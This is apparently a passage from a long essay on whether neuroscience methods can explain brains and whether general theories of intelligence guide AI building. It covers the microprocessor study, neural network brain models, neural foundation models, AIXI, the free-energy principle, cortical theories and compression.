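Even if neuroscientists had every measurement of the worm that they now lack, they would still have to work out how its nervous system operates. Nobody can easily check whether their methods are good enough to do this, because nobody knows the right answer for any brain. Eric Jonas, in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, describes the problem as circular, because researchers need the data to test their methods of analysis and need the methods to tell whether the data will be useful.

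Jonas, a computer scientist, and Konrad Kording (also spelled Körding), who later proposed the whole-worm project with Boyden, got around this problem by studying a machine that people had designed. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they treated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Atari games console, as if it were an animal's brain.

Enthusiasts had already dissolved the casing of several of these chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. They then wrote a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at each moment. It can run real games, and Jonas and Kording used three of them, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulator was too slow for anyone to play, so they recorded about the first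 ten seconds of each game as it started up.

Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. An instruction might be to add two numbers held in registers, which are small stores inside the chip. A circuit made of one-digit adders does the adding. Each adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would produce anything like this description.

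### What the analyses found

They first used a program to sort the transistors around three of the registers into types by their connections, as anatomists do with neurons. Some of the groups made sense. One contained transistors that store data in time with the chip's clock, and two others mostly turned a signal into its opposite. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not reveal the cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions.

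Next they disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

A neuroscientist who found neurons that an animal needed for only one behaviour might conclude that they were specialised for it. On the chip, the same reasoning would imply that some transistors were specialised for Donkey Kong, which is false, because the transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders. If Donkey Kong is the only game tested that uses a particular instruction while starting up, a transistor needed for that instruction will look specialised for Donkey Kong until someone tests another game that uses it.

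The biologist Yuri Lazebnik had made fun of this approach in a 2002 essay, "Can a biologist fix a radio?". In it, biologists shoot identical radios with metal particles and record which damaged parts go with which faults. They end up with a long catalogue of parts but still can't fix a radio. Lazebnik thought biologists needed a precise common language like the engineer's circuit diagram, which shows how the parts work together.

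Jonas and Kording also looked for tuning curves, which in neuroscience often plot how fast a neuron fires against some feature of what the animal sees, such as the angle of a line. For transistors, they plotted how often each one switched on against the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few transistors switched on much more often at a certain brightness, but none of the five illustrated in the paper is directly involved in setting the brightness. Their activity probably varied with the stage of the game, as the picture's brightness did.

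Correlations between transistors looked much like those between neurons. In a sample of 64 transistors, nearly every pair seemed almost independent, yet a model that treated all 64 as independent failed badly at predicting how often many would switch on together. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in neurons and taken it as a clue to how neurons interact. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity over small regions of the chip, they also found rhythms resembling brain waves, but these rhythms were by-products of the chip's computation and revealed little about it.

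To find out which regions influence which, they used Granger causality, a method that came from economics. It compares two predictions of a region's activity Y:

1. Predict Y(t) from Y's own past values.
2. Predict Y(t) from Y's past values and the past values of another region, X.

X is said to "Granger-cause" Y if Y can be predicted better from the past of both X and Y than from Y's past alone. But a falling barometer improves the prediction of a storm without causing it. The method correctly found that the chip's registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. However, it also reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and when the chip ran the game Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

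The last analysis used all the transistors at once. Dimensionality reduction looks for a few underlying signals that can account for a great deal of activity, in this case by finding two smaller tables whose product is close to the full record:

X ≈ W × H

X has a row for each transistor and a column for each moment. H contains six signals that vary over time, and W gives the amount of each signal in each transistor's activity. Jonas and Kording chose six because that number gave the most interpretable results. When they compared the six with 25 signals engineers had already identified, some matched the chip's clock and another matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These matches are real, but they would teach a person who knew nothing about computers only that something in the chip repeats regularly and something else alternates between two states.

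### Is a chip a fair test?

The 6502 differs from a brain in that a small team designed it in a few years, and its transistors have three terminals each, where a neuron receives thousands of inputs. Jonas and Kording admit that people should be sceptical about generalising from the chip to the brain, which evolved, but they point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It is small, it has no randomness, and experimenters can record or disable any part of it. If a method fails under these conditions, its users need some reason to expect it to succeed with a brain.

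However, the chip is an imperfect comparison in one respect. It is a general-purpose machine, and the program for Donkey Kong is stored outside it, so the game is not in the processor's wiring. Much of a fly's behaviour, by contrast, depends on dedicated wiring, which is why Shiu's model could correctly predict which neurons the fly needs for feeding. Disabling parts one by one should therefore work better on a fly than on a 6502. It is less clear how well this approach would work on the human cortex, since people use their cortex for chess and tax law, which it cannot have evolved to do.

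Another objection is that the study left out some of the best experiments. Tyler Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, describes how an investigator could start by varying the voltages on a single transistor and watching its output, which would soon show how it works. The investigator could then discover the logic gates by studying a handful of transistors, move on to a small circuit such as an adder, and put the pieces together using the wiring diagram. Jonas and Kording did force each transistor on, but the only effect they measured was whether a game started.

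Benster's method would probably work on the chip, and it resembles what Boyden and Körding now propose for the worm. Benster thinks the difficulty lies in applying it to a larger brain. Someone studying the chip would know when to stop and name a group of transistors, because adders and registers are distinct parts with clear jobs. Nobody knows what the equivalent parts of a brain are, or whether a brain divides up so neatly.

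The study also had no theory to test. The best neuroscience starts with a guess about what a circuit computes, as the work on the fly's compass did. Jonas and Kording agree that a theory would have helped, since anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. But they worry that the number of possible models of the brain is enormous. If the brain is fairly simple, someone may guess the right model and confirm it, but otherwise guessing may never produce the right one. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with the field's approaches in 2017.

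The paper is therefore convincing evidence against the hope that, with enough data, the standard analyses will reveal how a brain works. It is not evidence that brains are beyond understanding. A few years later, Kording and Xinyue Wang improved on one of the methods, Granger causality, by training a program on examples in which the true causes were already known. The program identified causes in the 6502 much better than Granger causality did. The clear weakness of this approach for studying brains is that there are very few known answers to train on. In August 2026, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault reviewed more than a decade of large-scale brain research in *The Future of the Brain, past and present* and judged that the field's analysis tools were mostly similar to those it had started with.

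### Artificial networks as models of the brain

Some neuroscientists start with an artificial neural network that can already do a task, such as recognising objects, instead of looking for patterns in the recordings. They then ask whether the network works like the part of the brain that does the same task.

To score the network, researchers show the same pictures to an animal and to the network. They record how strongly a neuron responds to each picture and how active each of the network's units is. Then they use some of the pictures to find the weights w that make this formula fit the neuron best:

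predicted response = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here the a's are the activities of the network's units and b is a constant. Researchers then use the same weights to predict the neuron's responses to pictures they had set aside. The score is usually the share of the variation in the neuron's responses that the formula accounts for, adjusted for noise. If a neuron is so erratic that a perfect model could account for only 60 percent of the variation, a network that accounts for 45 percent scores 45/60, or 75 percent.

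Since 2014, networks trained to recognise objects have predicted the responses of neurons well, even deep in the visual cortex, although their builders hadn't fitted them to any brain. Early layers of the network tend to match early stages of vision, and later layers match later stages. Understandably, people took this as evidence that the networks recognise objects the way the brain does.

A high score doesn't establish that, for at least two reasons. One is that features go together in ordinary photographs. A cat has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so a neuron that responds to the shape and a network unit that responds to the fur will be active for the same pictures. The unit will predict the neuron very well on those pictures, but not on a picture of a cat's outline filled in with elephant skin.

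The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues made this criticism in their 2023 paper "Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision". The usual benchmarks score networks on large collections of images without controlling what varies from one image to the next, so a good score doesn't show which features produced it. They preferred the psychologist's method of changing one thing at a time and seeing whether people and networks react in the same way. They found that the networks accounted for very few of the results psychologists had obtained this way. For instance, many networks identify objects mainly by texture, whereas people rely on shape.

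The other reason is that the formula can leave out any units that don't help predict the neurons. Suppose a network has three units that detect three different features, and the brain uses only the first. The formula will give the other two a weight of zero and predict the neurons perfectly. Predicting the network from the neurons, however, will work for only one of the three units.

Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Canada ran this reverse test on neurons recorded from primates, using 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images, plus 300 drawings, outlines and other stylised pictures. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All* quotes Kar as saying that the networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons could not predict many of the networks' features equally well. WAM's *Study finds AI processes visual information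 differently from human brain* (2026) reports the same imbalance. Some of the missing features might be present in neurons that nobody recorded. But Kar found no such imbalance when he compared one animal's neurons with another's, so unrecorded neurons are less likely to explain the whole result. The features that the networks shared with the brain also predicted people's behaviour better than the other features did.

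Language models have a similar problem with sentences that differ mainly in who does what to whom. *Мозг различает смысл предложений лучше языковых моделей* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an Australian experiment in which 30 people read 108 sentences in a brain scanner. Many used nearly the same words with the roles changed. In one, an operator brought equipment to a director, and in another the director brought the operator to the equipment. The researchers compared how different two sentences were in the brain's language areas with how different they were inside several computer models.

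Over all 5,778 possible pairs, most of which differed in their words, modern language models agreed best with people's judgements of which sentences were similar in meaning. For pairs with almost the same words, their correlation with brain activity was slightly negative, at about −0.05. A model that explicitly represented who did what reached about 0.07. Both correlations are tiny, so even the better model captured very little of the brain activity. GPT-4 also judged the sentences' similarity better when asked directly than its internal representations would suggest, and the researchers don't claim that language models fail to understand grammar. The experiment is good evidence for the narrower claim that a high average score can come almost entirely from the easy cases.

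### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the networks accept many of these results but reject the conclusion that the networks are useless as models. Tal Golan and colleagues replied to Bowers that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses about the brain rather than one hypothesis. If one network relies too much on texture, researchers can train another on different pictures and see whether it does better.

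In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Mariya Toneva (2026) concedes that nobody built AI models to explain the brain. She wants neuroscientists to interfere with and modify them, as biologists do with flies and mice. One such modification is "brain-tuning", in which researchers train a language model further so that its internal activity becomes more like recorded brain activity.

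The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick is more doubtful. She told The Brown Daily Herald for *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026) that "you can't explain one black box with another black box". Researchers can read every value in an artificial network and remove any unit, which nobody can do with a person. But Jonas and Kording had the same kind of access to their chip and still came nowhere near recovering its design. Toneva's plan therefore depends on whether people can work out what a trained network is doing, which is a separate research field with mixed results so far. In *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), Thomas Serre and Pavlick likewise call for researchers to connect the computations in these models to mechanisms in the brain.

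### Will large models of brain activity explain it?

The networks discussed so far learned from pictures or text, and researchers compared them with brains afterwards. A newer type learns directly from brain recordings. These networks are called foundation models, which are large networks trained on a broad collection of data and then adapted to many uses.

In April 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues published a model of the mouse visual cortex, trained on recordings from about 135,000 neurons in mice watching films. The model could predict how neurons would respond to kinds of image that were not in its training data, and it needed only a little extra data to do the same for a new mouse. In March 2026 Meta released TRIBE v2, which takes in video, sound and text and predicts the brain scan of a person exposed to them. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, Meta trained it on more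 than 1,000 hours of scans.

Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls the model a "digital twin of human neural activity" that lets researchers test theories without human subjects. But in IBM's *The brain in the machine*, Jean-Rémi King and others who created the model warn that its predictions still need experimental tests. The brain scans are also limited because they measure changes in blood oxygen, which lag seconds behind the activity of neurons. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) says such models complement mechanistic ones but don't replace them, since they don't directly explain how receptors, connections and the balance of excitation and inhibition produce brain activity.

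On 11 November 2026 *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Mineault and Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, about whether models like these will explain the brain or only predict it. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that models trained on enough brain data will keep improving, as language models did.

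According to the summary in the Society for Neuroscience's *Featured Panel Sessions* (2026), Mineault holds that foundation models are creating a "data ecosystem" in which prediction makes it possible to discover mechanisms. Experimenters can run only a limited number of experiments on an animal, but they can run millions overnight on a good model of its visual cortex and then test the most interesting results in the animal.

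One reason to expect artificial networks and brains to have something in common is the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which Minyoung Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. It holds that networks trained on enough varied data converge on the same internal picture of the world, because only one picture fits it. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, says that neuroscientists would have to change their methods drastically if this held exactly for the brain. He also says that the idea is controversial and that the match between networks and brains has gaps. Muzellec and Kar's result looks like one such gap, since complete convergence should have made the prediction work equally well in both directions.

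Other supporters go further than Mineault. The Transmitter's *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity* includes the claim that neuroscientists can uncover the brain's principles by combining large models, computing power and data. The microprocessor study gives a reason to doubt this. Jonas and Kording's simulator was already a perfect predictive model of the chip, giving the right value for every transistor at every moment, and no foundation model of a brain could do better. Yet the standard methods did not find the chip's adders and registers. A predictive model makes experiments much easier to run, but researchers still have to know which ones to run.

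There may also be no short rule to find. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* contrasts these models with Newton's laws, which its writer could simplify to explain to a nephew why he spins faster on a chair when he pulls in his arms and legs. A model with a vast number of parameters might never yield anything so compact. If so, neuroscientists would have a rule millions of numbers long without knowing why it holds, like the householder who knows only how much the clock loses in warm weather.

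Models that people build by hand are less powerful but easier to learn from. Anand Pathak and Richard Granger of Dartmouth College built a model of a loop between the cortex and the striatum, a deeper region that helps to select actions. They based it on what physiologists knew about the circuit and did not train it on recordings. Jasna Hodžić reports in *Computational model discovers new types of neurons hidden in decade-old dataset* that when the model learned to sort patterns of dots, some of its neurons kept predicting the wrong answer, and did so more strongly as learning went on. Earl Miller of MIT then went back to recordings from monkeys that had learned the same task about a decade earlier, and found neurons that behaved in the same way, which nobody had noticed before. Because the model's builders had put in each connection for a known reason, they were in a good position to investigate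 what caused this behavior.

### Does the model need a body?

Brunton's objection to the foundation models is that brains evolved to control bodies, so studying neural computation without a body limits what researchers can learn. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) gives her longer argument, based on feedback, biomechanics and modularity. Of these, feedback is the easiest to illustrate with the mouse experiments. A mouse watching a film can't control the next image, but in ordinary life its movements determine much of what it sees. A model trained on films therefore has little opportunity to learn how the brain uses this feedback.

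Biomechanics matters because the body's structure can produce some movement without control from the brain. Engineers have built two-legged toys that walk down a gentle slope without a motor or controller, just from the way their legs swing. A researcher who ignored an animal's legs might look in its brain for a computation that isn't there.

Brunton and her collaborators are building a model of the fruit fly that connects its mapped nervous system to a simulated body. Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026), in *The embodied brain*, list several uses for such models. Researchers can replay a recorded movement in the simulation to estimate quantities they could not measure in the animal, and can interfere with any part of the system to test a hypothesis. But a body doesn't guarantee that the brain model is right, as Eon's fly and the worm-brained fly showed.

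Brunton's case is strongest for walking, flying and reaching, where the computation depends on the mechanics of the limbs, and weaker for understanding a sentence or proving a theorem. She points out that the only systems everyone agrees are intelligent, people and some animals, all have bodies. But they also all breathe and sleep, so the fact that they have bodies doesn't by itself show that an engineered intelligence would need one.

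## Do general theories of intelligence say how to build it?

With a general theory of intelligence, neuroscientists might know what to look for in a brain, or engineers might be able to build intelligence without studying brains. Researchers have proposed several such theories, ranging from exact mathematics about an ideal agent to conjectures about what every patch of cortex does.

### A formula for intelligence

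Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, also has a mathematical form. In *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward, which the agent tries to maximise. Nearly any task fits this scheme, since the reward can come from winning a game or solving a puzzle. The intelligence of an agent π is

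Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and it never exceeds 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print it with a loop. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a high K, because no program much shorter than the record could reproduce it.

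Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the rule that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. When a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58 next.

Suppose there were only two environments. In one, the agent earns reward by alternating between two buttons, and in the other by winning at chess. Let K be 3 bits for the buttons and 5 bits for chess. These values are far too low, but they keep the numbers small. The weights are then 1/8 and 1/32.

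| Agent | Reward from buttons | Reward from chess | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess specialist | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2/8 + 1.0/32 ≈ 0.056 |
| General learner | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8/8 + 0.3/32 ≈ 0.109 |

The general learner scores almost twice as high, though the specialist collects more reward in total.

The measure ranks simple programs in a sensible order. Legg and Hutter put an agent that acts at random near the bottom. An agent that records which actions have brought reward scores higher, one that remembers more of its history scores higher still, and one that also looks two steps ahead scores highest of the four. The chess computer Deep Blue scores below all of these except the random agent, because it can only play chess. The formula therefore explains why memory and planning are useful to almost any agent, whatever its goals.

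### The perfect agent

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and assigns simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted well and lowers that of the others. Then it works through the possible futures under all the hypotheses and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because learning about its surroundings often brings more reward later.

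Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every string. If one could, somebody could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose K is more than a million bits. The second program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the first program can't exist. Trying every short program doesn't work either, because some never stop, and no general method can identify all of those.

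Even if someone supplied the values of K, no computer could do the planning. With two possible actions and two possible responses at each step, an agent looking 20 steps ahead must consider 4²⁰ futures (about a trillion) for each hypothesis.

An ideal that nobody can reach may still be useful if people can get steadily closer to it. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter asked whether a program could keep revising its answer until it settled on AIXI's choice, even if nobody could tell when it had settled. No program can do this for AIXI itself, partly because no program can always determine whether two actions are exactly tied. But a program can do it for an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best. They thought a theory that could not be approximated even in this way would be useless for guiding practical research.

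### How much depends on the reference machine?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the example above, suppose the language had chess built in, so that K fell to 1 bit for chess and rose to 4 for the buttons. The ranking would then reverse without any change to the agents, because the specialist would score 0.2/16 + 1.0/2, or about 0.51, and the general learner 0.8/16 + 0.3/2, or 0.20.

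Legg and Hutter knew about this problem and expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple languages. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that it can be arbitrarily large. They constructed a language in which AIXI initially considers it very probable that it will receive zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary rule, such as always pressing the left button. AIXI therefore follows the rule as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so, and following the rule gives it no evidence that this belief is false. By choosing suitable languages, they could bring AIXI's score close to the minimum and the score of any computable rule close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

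Their languages are contrived, so this doesn't show that AIXI would misbehave with a sensible one. But nobody has found a principled way to say which languages are sensible. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects any use of Occam's razor to justify the measure, though it welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions.

AIXI also cannot model itself or another AIXI as part of its environment, because it considers only computable environments and AIXI is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of the world they reason about.

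### What engineers have made of AIXI

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, described the first version of AIXI that a computer could feasibly run. It considers only a limited family of hypotheses and samples possible futures instead of working through them all. It learned small games, including a simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the formula into a rough test by generating random environments in a tiny programming language and averaging an agent's results across them.

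The theory does not even settle what sort of agent to build. Until recently, every agent proved optimal in such general environments kept a model of the world and planned with it, as AIXI does. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced one that doesn't. This agent predicts only how much reward will follow each action, chooses the action with the best prediction, and occasionally acts at random. Kim and Lee proved that it eventually performs as close to the optimum as its designer likes, provided that its hypotheses include the correct prediction of its own future rewards. An engineer can't use these proofs to decide whether to give a machine a world model, because both sorts of agent do well given unlimited time and computing power.

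*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, agrees that the theory has had little practical influence. It considers AIXI mathematically well understood but calls practical algorithms that scale "elusive". It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't provide a recipe for a modern combustion engine, and accepts that people may build a superintelligent machine before anyone unifies the theory with the practice of deep learning.

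I think the comparison flatters AIXI. → 

Engineers can use thermodynamics to calculate that an engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half its heat into work, but nobody can calculate how far a given machine falls short of AIXI. Legg and Hutter also deliberately left efficiency out of their definition of intelligence, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. That is reasonable in a definition, but engineers mostly need to know how to get good results from limited time, data and computing power.

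The theory seems impossible to falsify, because a definition is neither true nor false and the theorems hold however brains work. A critic can only argue that the definition fails to capture what people mean by intelligence.

### Is reward enough?

In the 2021 paper "Reward is enough", David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could produce every ability associated with intelligence. A squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger must recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, climb trees and keep track of rivals. On this view, nobody needs a separate theory of perception, memory or social life.

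This hypothesis concerns where abilities come from and explains little about how an agent could acquire them in a reasonable time. Silver and his colleagues offered no guarantee of how much experience a learning agent would need. Evolution arguably maximised something like reward and did produce intelligence, but it took hundreds of millions of years. A failed attempt to build such an agent would not refute the hypothesis, because its defenders could always blame the environment or the learning method.

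### The free-energy principle

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, starts from the fact that living things must keep themselves within narrow limits. A fish that finds itself on dry land is having sensations that are very improbable for a fish, and it will soon die. Friston proposes that animals avoid such surprises by reducing a quantity called variational free energy:

F = Σ q(s) ln[q(s)/p(s)] − Σ q(s) ln p(o|s)

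Here o is what the animal observes, and s is a possible cause. The animal's belief in each cause is p(s) before the observation and q(s) afterwards, and p(o|s) is the probability of the observation given that cause. The first sum is a penalty for changing beliefs. The second, with its minus sign, is a prediction error, which is large when the new beliefs make the observation improbable.

Suppose a woman in bed thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is raining, then hears tapping on the roof. The probability of tapping is 80 percent if it is raining and 10 percent if it is dry.

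| New belief in rain | Cost of changing beliefs | Prediction error | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| 67 percent | 0.51 | 0.92 | 1.43 |
| 100 percent | 1.61 | 0.22 | 1.83 |

Ignoring the tapping leaves a large prediction error, and becoming certain of rain changes her beliefs too much. Free energy is lowest at two-thirds, which is also the answer from probability theory. Animals can also reduce free energy by acting. A man who expects to be warm but feels cold can put on a coat instead of changing his expectation. Friston calls this active inference, and it is attractive because one quantity covers perception, learning and action.

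As *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) notes, minimising free energy favours actions that lead to highly predictable states. Critics have therefore asked why animals don't find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston and his colleagues answered that animals expect to be fed and warm, so an empty room would soon become very surprising.

That answers the puzzle, but the explanation then depends mostly on which expectations the animal is said to have. If a theorist may attribute to an animal any expectation that fits its behaviour, no behaviour could count against the principle. Even a hunger striker would be minimising free energy, because he expects not to eat.

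Friston accepts that nobody can falsify the free-energy principle itself, and says scientists should test the particular models they derive from it. He compares it to the principle of least action in physics, a general method for writing down theories. In 2023 Takuya Isomura, Friston and colleagues tested such a model on rat neurons growing in a dish. They stimulated the neurons with mixtures of signals from two hidden sources, and over time some neurons came to respond mainly to one source. The model, fitted to the early recordings, predicted the later changes.

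This was a fair test of the model, although other theories of how synapses change might have passed it too. The comparison with physics is less convincing. Physicists value the principle of least action because, given the right formula for a system, it makes precise and correct predictions about planets, light and much else. The free-energy principle has few such successes so far.

Engineers have built working systems with the free energy principle. In 2025 researchers at VERSES, a company where Friston is chief scientist, tested a program called AXIOM on ten simple video games. Within 10,000 steps of play it learned most of them better than leading deep-learning programs, using a much smaller model. But the researchers had designed the games themselves, and they built into AXIOM the assumption that a scene consists of separate objects that move in simple ways. That assumption may explain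 AXIOM's speed as much as the free energy principle does, and learning ten small games falls far short of general intelligence.

### One algorithm for the whole cortex

In the 1950s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that processes touch and found that neurons above and below one another responded to the same kind of touch at about the same place on the body. In 1978 he proposed that these vertical columns of neurons perform the same basic operation throughout the cortex. Visual and auditory areas would then differ mainly because one receives signals from the eyes and the other from the ears. If he was right, an engineer who understood one column would be close to understanding them all.

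Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eye reached the auditory cortex. Neurons there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use the rewired area to see. In people who have been blind from an early age, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and disrupting it with magnetic pulses causes reading errors.

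However, the ferrets' rewired cortex had a less orderly layout than normal visual cortex, and they saw less sharply with it. The cortex also varies more than Mountcastle's proposal suggests. The layer that receives most sensory input is thick in visual cortex and barely visible in motor cortex. In monkeys, a typical pyramidal neuron at the front of the brain has many times more synapses than one in the primary visual cortex. Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams pointed out in 2005 that some squirrel monkeys have clear columns for the left and right eyes while others have almost none, with no obvious effect on their sight.

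The ferret experiments show that one patch of cortex can learn to do at least part of another's job. This is good evidence for a shared method of learning, but it doesn't show what the method is. The variations might be minor adjustments to a common circuit, or they might be what gives people, unlike ferrets, the ability to talk.

Jeff Hawkins, founder of the research company Numenta, has proposed that the common operation is learning models of objects. In his Thousand Brains theory, each column learns complete models by tracking where its input lies on the object. For example, a column that receives signals from a fingertip can learn a model of a mug by combining what the finger feels with where it is on the mug. Thousands of columns do this at once, then combine their results to identify the object, a step the theory calls voting.

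Scientists can test this theory much more directly than the free-energy principle. If Hawkins is right, signals for location should appear throughout the cortex, even in areas that handle raw sensation. In 2021 Xiaoyang Long and Sheng-Jia Zhang reported cells in the touch area of rats' brains that track the animal's position in a room. The finding is encouraging, but the theory requires every column to have signals for positions on objects.

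Numenta began the Thousand Brains Project, now a separate non-profit, to build software on these ideas. Its open-source program, Monty, moves a simulated sensor over an object and compares what it senses with models it has learned. In 2025 Niels Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on a standard set of household objects. It recognised the objects and their orientations, and could learn new objects without forgetting old ones. Its learning used much less computation than that of standard deep networks. The researchers described Monty as still at an early stage. It perceives objects but does not converse or prove theorems, and nobody has shown that repeating the same operation more times would be enough for either.

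### Learning as compression

A program that predicts well can also compress. A good code needs 1 bit to record a word that the program gave a probability of 1/2, and 6 bits for a word it gave a probability of 1/64. In general, a word with probability p needs −log₂ p bits, so training a language model to predict text also trains it to compress text. Genewein and colleagues see this as a link between AIXI, which favours short descriptions, and today's language models. They think the link gives some support to the idea that current methods can achieve a lot, but they call such arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

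In *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) build a whole theory around compression. Co-author Yi Ma of the University of Hong Kong has worked on the theory since 2018. They present the book as a first attempt at a "Mathematical Theory of Intelligence", at the level of learning knowledge from data and storing it as memory.

The theory starts from the observation that real data vary in far fewer ways than they could. A 100-by-100 greyscale photograph consists of 10,000 numbers, but photographs of a mug turning on a turntable differ only in the mug's angle. A learner that discovers this can describe each photograph with one number, the angle, instead of 10,000. Buchanan and colleagues argue that nearly all modern machine learning is a search for such hidden structure.

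They also use the idea to explain why networks have layers. Suppose a program looks for the x that minimises (x − 3)² by repeatedly moving x in the direction that reduces it. With a suitable step size, each step replaces x with 0.5x + 1.5. Starting from 0, three steps give 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, each closer to 3. Three layers of a network, each with a weight of 0.5 and a constant of 1.5, would do the same calculation. Buchanan and colleagues interpret standard networks, including the transformers behind language models, as sequences of such steps, in which each layer makes the data's representation more compact and better organised.

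Ma's group also used this explanation to design a network. They chose a measure of compression and worked out the steps that improve it, which gave them a network called CRATE that resembles a transformer. They reported results close to those of standard transformers on image recognition. Of all these theories, this one comes nearest to a principle an engineer could use, because it specifies parts and how to connect them. Researchers can also test it by measuring whether each layer compresses the data and whether networks designed this way work better than others.

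Still, the engineers already had transformers, which others had found largely by trial and error. Training also still sets most of CRATE's weights, so the theory explains the network's layout more than what it learns. The broader claim that intelligence is compression is much harder to test than the specific one. File-compression programs compress data, but no one considers them intelligent, and an agent needs more than a compact record of the world to decide what to do.

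Buchanan and colleagues are fairly careful about how much they claim. The 2026 edition of their book is subtitled *A Mathematical Theory of Memory*, and in the last chapter they try to separate the levels of intelligence they think they understand from those they don't. They hope scientists can eventually study the more advanced levels mathematically too.

### Is human intelligence general at all?

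These theories try to explain intelligence in general, but leading researchers disagree about whether people have general intelligence. In late 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He said that people are terrible at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to search through many possible moves.

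Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but thought that brains, like Turing machines, could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

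LeCun and three colleagues answered him at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that what brains could do with unlimited resources is irrelevant, because real brains have little time, memory or attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good only by human standards.

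They are right about the fraction. Writing down an arbitrary rule that turns 60 yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer takes 2⁶⁰ bits, or about 10¹⁸. To hold one such rule, each of the brain's synapses would have to store more than 10,000 bits. But nearly all of these rules are patternless lists that no physical machine of reasonable size could learn either. Legg and Hutter's formula gives them almost no weight, because their K is enormous. People's failure to learn these rules is therefore a poor reason to call human intelligence specialised.

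The chess example is better, because chess has short rules and a cheap computer can now beat any person at it. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score very well on their measure, since much of the brain is set up to process information from the senses.

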